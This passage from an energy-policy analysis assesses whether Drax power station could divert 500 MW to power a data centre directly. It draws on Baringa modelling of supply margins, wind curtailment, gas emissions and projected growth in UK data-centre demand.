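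The model removed 2 GW, four times the 500 MW that would be diverted, so its result is decent evidence that Britain could replace the energy. It is weaker evidence that Britain could meet peak demand, because the model covered a single year of demand and weather, which may not include the rare combinations of cold, still air and broken plant that threaten supply. By comparison, NESO tests 30,000 scenarios for each winter. The result also depends on Britain adding 82 GW of renewable capacity between 2023 and 2030, which makes it less useful for the winter of 2028/29.

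Elks and colleagues went further and assumed that Drax would close completely in 2027. In their two faster scenarios, Britain still got 94% to 96% of its power from clean sources by 2030. Baringa did the modelling for this report too, according to NRDC's *New Reports Confirm UK Can Reach Clean Energy Targets Without Drax*. The target remained within reach with Drax closed, which NRDC describes less precisely as a finding that Drax wouldn't be needed.

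Baringa's two pieces of work are consistent. Over a year, wind and solar can supply the clean electricity that Drax would have produced, but other plants still have to run on the evening when supply is tightest. The plan by Elks and colleagues therefore keeps about as much gas capacity in 2030 as Britain has today. Under that plan, Britain can manage without Drax if those gas plants stay open and somebody pays for them.

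Neither report rules out releasing 500 MW, but both are weak on demand. In the E3G modelling, demand grows by 20% by 2030 as people switch to electric cars and heating, and a boom in data centres would add to that.

### Windy nights and gas use

For most of the year there is no shortage, and the effect of direct supply depends on the weather.

On a night when wind farms are producing 500 MW more than the country can use, NESO pays them to switch off if there is no data centre. A data centre buying from the grid could use the surplus if the lines could carry it to Yorkshire. With direct supply, Drax would burn wood to power the computers and the wind farms would still switch off. The wind farms would be no worse off than with no data centre, but the country would miss the chance to use their surplus power.

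If that happened for 1,000 hours a year, the data centre would use 0.5 TWh of wood-fired electricity that wind could have supplied. Drax would burn about 260,000 tonnes of pellets to make it. The true figure could be much lower, because a lot of the wasted wind power is in Scotland and can't reach Drax either.

Running two units for the data centre would make matters slightly worse. Each has a minimum stable output of 300 MW, according to Baringa, so together they would produce at least 600 MW and send the 100 MW that the data centre didn't use to the grid when it wasn't needed. However, a large spinning generator connected to the grid helps to keep frequency and voltage steady, which an isolated unit would not do. This help is useful when most of the power comes from wind, and NESO sometimes pays plants to run in order to provide it.

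On still days, direct supply saves gas. A data centre elsewhere on the grid would need another 4.4 TWh a year. If gas plants supplied all of it, they would release about 1.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 4.0 million tonnes from Drax's chimneys. In practice, wind and solar would supply some of the electricity, so the gas saving would be smaller.

The saving is smaller if Drax supplies the data centre by cutting the supported output it sends to the public grid. In Baringa's model, about 40% of Drax's output over the four years replaced British gas generation, 25% replaced imports and 2% replaced renewables, with most of the rest probably going to exports. On those shares, if the grid lost 1.2 TWh a year, Britain would generate another 0.5 TWh from gas and import another 0.3 TWh. The extra gas generation would release about 0.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.5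 million if gas replaced all 1.2 TWh.

Direct supply would have little effect on market prices in the hours when the unit would otherwise be idle, because neither its output nor the data centre's demand would enter the market. On evenings when spare capacity is low, direct supply would raise prices because NESO and suppliers would have to turn to more expensive plants sooner.

### Data centre demand across Britain

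The Drax plan is a small part of a much larger increase in electricity demand. Britain now has about 1.8 GW of data centres, according to Gabbatiss's Carbon Brief analysis, *CO2 from UK data centres could be 'hundreds of times' higher* (2026). Ofgem has counted proposals for about 140 more, which would need 50 GW. Of these, 71 projects needing about 20 GW have reached a final investment decision. The Drax project hasn't, so its gigawatt would be on top of that 20 GW.

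Average UK electricity demand was about 37 GW in 2025. If all 20 GW were built and ran at 90% of full load, as Gabbatiss assumes, they would add 18 GW. That is more than twice the growth in the E3G modelling and three times NESO's current margin. Unlike electric cars, data centres also can't easily delay their demand until after the evening peak.

Gas would probably fill much of the gap if new clean generation came too slowly. Gabbatiss calculated that 11.2 GW of AI data centres would cause about 2 million tonnes of emissions a year if gas supplied 5% of their power, and over 30 million if they relied on it heavily. The government's highest estimate for the same capacity was 0.14 million tonnes. After Carbon Brief asked about that assessment, the government withdrew it for updating.

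Compared with those numbers, 500 MW at Drax is too small to determine whether Britain has enough electricity, but the precedent might matter more. If ten data centres each took 500 MW from an existing power station, they would use 5 GW, most of today's margin. Unlike a developer that builds new turbines or batteries, one that takes over part of an existing station adds no generating capacity, unless the station would otherwise have closed.
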